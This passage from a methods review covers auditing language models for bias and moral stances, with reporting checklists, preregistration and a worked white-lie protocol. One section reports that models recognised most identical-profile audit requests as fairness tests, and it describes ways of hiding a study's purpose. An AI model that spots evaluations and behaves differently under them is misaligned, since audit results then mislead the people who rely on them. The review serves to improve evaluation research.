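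In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, stronger CVs raised callbacks from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding ones. Under Neumark's assumptions, the weaker response suggests that unobserved qualifications vary more among Black applicants. When callback rates are this low, greater variation should raise a group's callback rate, so the raw gap would understate the penalty for having a Black-sounding name. The evidence is weak, though, because the improvement for Black-sounding names was not statistically significant.

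It is unclear whether language models respond to unseen variation as employers might, but any yes-or-no verdict involves a threshold. In Gaebler and colleagues' initial analysis of the real applicants, GPT-3.5 gave the top score more often to Black and Hispanic candidates than to white ones. When the researchers counted the top two scores as a pass, white candidates passed more often. The estimates were imprecise and the candidates may have differed in ability, but the results still show how a cutoff can change the direction of a gap.

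In a study of white lies, a researcher can make the scenario more complete by stating the liar's motive and what the friend stands to lose. She can also vary the stakes from trivial to serious and collect ratings alongside yes-or-no verdicts. If women get more lenient verdicts than men at low stakes and harsher ones at high stakes, a difference in spread is one possible cause, and reporting a single gap between them would be misleading.

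### An audit of the audit

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether the format of an audit can reverse its result. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage.

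The study combined 12 profiles in each field with 40 names and made 40,726 requests to five models. The models rated profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four candidates at a time. The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing.

To check that their study could detect an effect, the researchers added artificial gaps of known size to the triage rankings. They measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and a gap of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. In hiring, after collecting more data, they could rule out a ranking penalty for Black candidates as large as the biggest one in the earlier study, but they could not rule out a penalty that large in lending or triage.

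The order of the candidates had a clearer effect than their names. Being listed first gave an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of a name. The difference between these effects is not statistically significant, so the paper's title overstates its findings. Gillani and Baig similarly found that doctors fared 6.2 percentage points worse when listed last than when listed first, about twice the largest effect of ethnicity. Vohra and Ravikiran found that list position mattered about as much as demographics, but Young and Matthews cite them as showing this for the choice between rating and ranking.

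Vohra and Ravikiran also found an error in their own robustness check. When they reworded the instructions, Black candidates seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white ones. The schedule for this check had paired particular names with particular profiles, and the profiles with Black names had lower original ratings (2.96 against 3.39). Comparing the same profiles across wordings reduced the effect to −0.01. Randomising or crossing the full design doesn't guarantee that every subset of the data is balanced, so smaller studies should check each subset.

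Researchers can also guard against hindsight bias by publishing numerical forecasts. Gillani and Baig tested four Claude models on 50 sets of doctors each, used the results to predict the models' choices in all 3,024 sets, and archived the predictions with a timestamp. Nobody has checked the forecasts yet, because Gillani and Baig lacked the access to run the full audit. The pilot also ran inside a coding tool with its own system prompt, so a forecast could be wrong because the setting changed. The practice is still worth copying, because a researcher who predicts an 8-point gap for new wordings of the white-lie question can more easily be proved wrong than one who explains the gap afterwards.

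### What does not transfer to models

Bertrand and Mullainathan sampled many employers, about 88% of whom treated white and Black applicants equally, mostly by calling nobody back. Another 8.4% favoured white applicants and 3.5% favoured Black applicants. An audit of one language model has a single respondent, so its average gap doesn't describe a population of decision-makers as theirs does. Its results can still generalise across names, cases and wordings if it samples enough of them and the analysis allows for clustering. Vohra and Ravikiran's study tested five models, which is a small sample of models no matter how many requests it sent to each.

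A model may also detect that it is being audited. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical profiles under different names, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the profiles differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence about race. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described 89% of the identical-profile requests as tests of fairness or bias.

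Mixing profiles of different quality hid the purpose much better. When the models answered in their own words, they described only 2% of requests as such tests. When the researchers offered a list of possible purposes, the figure rose to 70%, but it was 74% for placebo requests that compared no demographic groups, so the list evidently led the models to that answer. A study of white lies should therefore keep the woman's lie and the man's lie in separate conversations, as with randomly assigned users, and any question about the study's purpose should be open-ended.

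Finally, calls to a model are cheap, so a researcher can run enough of them to make almost any difference statistically significant. If a model accepts about half of all white lies, 77,000 runs of each version are enough to make a gap of half a percentage point between women and men significant. The gap is real for those prompts but too small to matter much.

The remedy is to decide in advance the largest gap that would be too small to matter. Gillani and Baig chose 1.5 percentage points, and Abdullah X chose 0.10 standard deviations. The researcher then checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that margin on either side of zero. With a margin of 3 points, an interval from 0.1 to 0.9 shows a difference that is statistically significant but negligible. An interval from −4 to 6 is inconclusive, although a researcher using a conventional test would report "no significant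 difference". An interval from 5 to 11 shows a gap large enough to report, at least for the lies and wordings the researcher sampled.

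## Reporting standards and a worked protocol

Readers can judge a claim that a model rejects white lies only if they know which model answered, what prompts it received, and how the researchers handled replies that took no side. Published papers often omit the exact model version or the prompts, and several groups have written guides to correct this.

### The GUIDE-LLM checklist

In *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026) present GUIDE-LLM, which explicitly covers studies of the model itself. They developed it through a Delphi process, in which experts answer questionnaires independently over several rounds, between which the organisers revise the proposal.

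A core team of ten drafted 29 items. In the first round, 68 experts rated each one from −2 (strongly exclude) to +2 (strongly include). The team dropped environmental impact, the only item with a negative average, and merged others, leaving 22. In the second round, the same 68 experts and 12 new ones voted to include or exclude each item, with no option to abstain. An item needed more than two-thirds of the votes, and 14 passed.

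| Group | What researchers report | Votes to include |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model's role in the project | 97.5% |
| | Degree of automation | 73.8% |
| Model | Exact version and date of access | 100% |
| | Means of access, and whether calls were separate | 85.0% |
| | Settings, including number of runs | 93.8% |
| | Customisation | 83.8% |
| | Memory across sessions | 78.8% |
| Prompts | Exact prompts | 98.8% |
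| | System-wide instructions | 87.5% |
| Data | Handling of personal or sensitive data | 75.0% |
| Validation | Human checks of the output | 85.0% |
| | Processing of the output, such as filtering | 77.5% |
| Reproducibility | Code for the calls | 85.0% |
| Competing interests | Funding and other ties | 72.5% |

The other eight items became optional. Conversation transcripts missed the threshold by one vote, with 53 out of 80. Support for the others was 60.0% for possible biases in the model's behaviour, 56.2% for leaks of test material into training data, 56.2% for ethical implications, 55.0% for computing resources, 53.8% for reasons for choosing the model, 48.8% for comparison with other models or methods, and 36.2% for reasons for the prompt design.

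Several experts told the team that they had voted against items they considered important but not widely applicable. That makes sense for a checklist that must also suit projects that use a model to sort social media posts. But in an interview about norms, the transcripts are the data and the prompt is the measuring instrument. Readers therefore need to know why the researcher thinks her different wordings of a question are equivalent, whether her dilemmas may have appeared in the model's training data, and whether a tendency to answer "no" could explain the result. She needs to compare models only if she wants to make claims about more than one.

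Completing the checklist doesn't make a design valid. A researcher who asked a chatbot once about white lies and concluded that it "thinks white lies are wrong" could fill in all 14 items truthfully. Feuerriegel and colleagues intend the checklist to make choices visible, but they leave those choices to researchers.

### Two guides written mainly for other uses

*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task force report commissioned by the American Association for Public Opinion Research, recommends judging a model's work by its validity, performance, sensitivity to small changes, and reliability under repetition. The report treats an AI respondent as a model that simulates people, so it suggests measuring performance by comparing the model's answers with human ones. That comparison doesn't apply when researchers ask about a model's own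 stance on white lies, but the other three criteria still do.

Their rules on terminology are useful too. They reserve "survey" and "poll" for data that come mainly from people, and object to calling generated responses "participants". They also advise against reporting the number of AI instances, because they are not independent and the count depends on technical details. A study of the model itself still has to report its number of runs, but as a setting rather than a sample size.

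*A Primer for Evaluating Large Language Models in Social-Science Research* (Abdurahman, Salkhordeh Ziabari et al., 2025) concentrates on models used to code text or simulate people. Its checklist requires testing several prompts only where the research question calls for robustness. Claims about a model's values always call for robustness, so they always require these tests.

They make preregistration optional, partly because a researcher who uses a model to code text can show afterwards that its codes match people's. A study of a model's own stance can't be checked this way, so fixing the plan in advance matters more.

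### Three ways to repeat a study

Researchers use "replication" and "reproducibility" in different senses, so it is clearer to describe what a second team would actually do.

| What the second team does | What it needs | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the analysis on the saved replies | The replies, codes and scripts | The published numbers follow from the data |
| Sends the same prompts to the same model | The prompts and settings, and a model still in service | The result was not chance or a brief fault |
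| Uses new wordings or other models | A clear statement of the claim | The conclusion does not depend on the original prompts or model |

The first two kinds of repetition can succeed even when the conclusion is wrong. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that a researcher can try prompts until one gives the result she wants, and that anyone who reruns that prompt on the same model may then get the same result.

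### A ranking that depended on unrecorded choices

In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) audited his own study of eight models. Each model had repeatedly listed the rules and conditions in a set of prompts, and Sarkar had ranked the models by how closely their lists agreed between runs. A ranking of models by honesty would use the same kind of table, although Sarkar's task had nothing to do with norms.

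Only one of the seven claims and assumptions examined remained strongly supported: that gpt-oss-120b was the least consistent model. It ranked last in 99% of resamples of the prompts, while the top model stayed first in only 68%. The top model's score was based on three prompts, compared with 22 for the runner-up.

Some models had processed the same prompt in more than one round of data collection, so the analysis needed a rule for choosing which round to use. It would be reasonable to prefer either the round with the larger budget or the earliest round. Switching rules changed the figures for four of the eight models, the rank of three, and the share of perfectly consistent results, which went from 27.6% to 20.5%. Sarkar had at one point applied the earliest-round rule without recording it.

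One ambiguous setting, the tolerance, had a larger effect. The documentation gave it as 5%, but the code used 0.05 list items. Results settled before the final run in 80 of 98 cases under the documented rule and in 50 under the code's rule.

Four of the eight models went out of service within ten weeks, so nobody can repeat the full study. Sarkar could still check much of the analysis because he had saved 293 raw outputs. An ordinary results table would have shown none of these choices, though one self-audit can't establish how common such problems are.

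### Fixing the analysis in advance

To preregister a study, researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan with a timestamp before they collect the data. Readers can then tell planned tests from patterns the researchers noticed later. Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that experiments on models particularly need preregistration, because researchers can try another version for pennies and the paper won't show that they did.

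She demonstrated the problem using anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. Her 2,430 versions of the experiment differed in features such as the model, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, a researcher could have reported a human-like anchoring effect, no effect or a reversed one.

Researchers using Vaccaro's preregistration template report verbatim prompts, exact model identifiers, rules for refusals, and a history of pilot testing. The pilot history matters because a researcher who tried fifteen prompts before choosing one may have had good reasons, but she may also have chosen the prompt that gave the answer she expected.

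Thomas and colleagues propose registering the plan and then running it on the first eligible model released afterwards, because no one can tune a prompt to a model that does not exist yet. They tested this with two tasks in which the true effect was zero. In one, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the later day had fewer about half the time. Across 20 models and 11 configurations, 72.7% of the false effects in the food-diary task and 73.9% in the other task did not recur in the next model. In their preregistered test, six of seven false effects did not recur.

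The food-diary figure is weak evidence that tuned prompts stop working on new models. Thomas and colleagues used 100 pairs of days and counted a false effect whenever a model chose the later day at least 53% of the time. A model that guessed at random would do so in about 31% of tests, so chance alone would make about 69% of false effects disappear in the next model. The protocol is still useful because it also blocks chance findings.

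In research on norms, the next model is a different subject, so if it accepts white lies and its predecessor rejected them, both findings may be correct. Holding out some wordings protects a claim about one model better than testing the next model does. The researcher writes 24 wordings and randomly picks 12 to develop her prompts and codebook. She does not send the other 12 to any model until she has registered her plan, and she bases the published result only on them.

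Researchers more often test a single alternative wording. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) changed the instructions and the statements to be rated in its robustness check, but kept the scenarios and ran the check on one model. Such a check can expose a fragile result, but one alternative can't show how much answers vary across wordings.

### Showing every reasonable analysis

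Even a registered plan contains choices that another researcher might reasonably have made differently. A multiverse analysis runs all the defensible versions of the plan and reports every result.

Suppose 960 runs of the white-lie question produce 300 plain rejections of the lie, 150 replies that such a lie is usually wrong but fine about a haircut, 200 acceptances, 260 replies that set out both sides, 40 refusals and 10 unreadable replies. The lean is the percentage of replies against the lie minus the percentage that accept it.

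| Coding of "usually wrong, but fine about a haircut" | Lean, all runs | Lean, only runs that took a side |
|---|---|---|
| Against the lie | +26 | +38 |
| Both sides | +10 | +20 |
| Accepts the lie | −5 | −8 |

Leaving out the replies that took no side exaggerates the lean, but its direction depends on how the 150 qualified answers are coded. Four positive results out of six don't mean the claim has a two-thirds chance of being true. If the researcher thinks one coding fits her claim best, she should say why before she sees the data, and still publish the results from the other codings.

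The multiverse analysis should also vary the model judge. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which applies this method to computational social science, found that switching language models could change the estimates.

Plans also change during a study. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), a study of whether models act on their own moral judgment, documents 17 dated amendments to its plan. Its rule for any change made after seeing data was to report the verdict with and without the change. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) used a stricter rule that downgraded every confirmatory claim to "descriptive only" if any deviation was recorded. The first rule suits a norms study better, because readers can still see the result of the planned test and how much the change mattered.

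### A protocol for the white-lie question

In *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) advise researchers to define the target of inference first. Here the claim is that in March, this model tended to oppose lying to a friend to spare their feelings, across wordings and askers, and that its advice to users tended the same way.

The main part of the study asks for the model's verdict.

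| Element | Versions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 12 held-out wordings | To show that the lean does not depend on one phrase |
| Polarity | "Is it acceptable?" and "Is it wrong?" | To cancel a habit of saying "no" |
| Option order | "Yes or no" and "no or yes" | To cancel a preference for one position |
| Asker | Reveals nothing; makes a neutral remark; has lied to a friend; has heard such a lie from a friend | To detect siding with the user |
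| Runs | 5, on five different days | To measure chance and catch unusual days |

This makes 12 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 5 = 960 calls per model and date. Each call opens a new conversation with memory off, and the model may answer in its own words. The program runs each of the 192 combinations once a day, in random order. The researcher keeps the provider's default settings and saves every full reply with its date, model identifier and prompt.

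A second part compares the model's verdicts with its conduct in 12 everyday situations where someone might lie, such as a dull wedding speech. The model judges the lie in each situation under both polarities and both option orders, with five runs of each combination. In separate conversations, a user in the same situation asks the model what to say, in four phrasings with five runs each. The judgments and the conversations take 240 calls each, which brings the total to 1,440.

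Two people code a random sample of 200 replies without knowing which model gave each reply, the date or who asked the question. A model judge codes all the replies, and the plan states how closely it must agree with the human coders before the researcher relies on it. GUIDE-LLM calls for separate details of each model that has a different task, so the judge needs its own entry.

The plan also fixes what happens to replies that don't give a verdict:

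- The program repeats a call only if no reply arrives, and logs the repeat.
- Every reply stays in the total, including refusals and replies that set out both sides.
- A person reads any reply that the judge can't classify.
- If more than half the replies take no side, that becomes the main finding.
- The researcher compares refusal rates between askers before she compares their leans.

Because runs of the same wording are clustered, she calculates the lean for each wording and treats the 12 results as independent observations. If their standard deviation is 20 points, the standard error is 20/√12, or 5.8 points, and the 95% interval extends about 13 points on either side of the average.

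She also sets 10 points as the smallest lean worth reporting. The claim has support if the whole interval lies above +10, the lean is positive for all four askers, and the model advises the lie in fewer than half of its replies to users. With an interval that wide, the observed lean would have to be at least 23 points.

Any of these results would count against the claim:

- The whole interval for the overall lean lies below +10.
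- For any one asker, the whole interval lies below zero.
- The model advises users to tell the lie in more than half of its replies.

Any result in between is inconclusive, and she has to report it that way. The parts of the claim can also fail separately. If the model condemns the lie but usually recommends telling it, she can still report its verdict but has to drop the statement about advice.

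She repeats the whole study in September with the same files. If the difference between the two dates varies across wordings by 20 points, she can reliably detect a change of about 16 points. If the company has retired the model by then, she studies its successor as a new model.

### What a small team can cut

Each cut below starts from the full design and removes part of the claim.

| Cut | Verdict calls left | What the team can no longer claim |
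|---|---|---|
| Only the asker who reveals nothing | 240 | That the lean holds whoever asks |
| Two runs instead of five | 384 | A good estimate of how often one form gets the same answer |
| One polarity | 480 | A stance, because a habit of saying "no" could explain the answers |
| One option order | 480 | A stance, because the position of "no" could explain the answers |
| Three wordings instead of 12 | 240 | That the lean holds across wordings |
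| No advice task | 960 | Anything about conduct |
| No second date | 960 | That the lean lasted beyond March |

A team should cut repeated runs before wordings. With only three wordings and the same standard deviation, the 95% interval extends about 50 points on either side of the average, so even a strong lean would usually be inconclusive.

The calls cost little, but reading 960 replies at a minute each takes 16 hours. A student working alone could keep the 12 wordings, both polarities and both option orders, but use only one anonymous asker and two runs. That leaves 96 replies, which she can code in an afternoon, with a second person checking a sample. If the interval excludes her threshold, she can report that in March this model's answers leaned against lying to spare a friend's feelings when the user gave no personal information.
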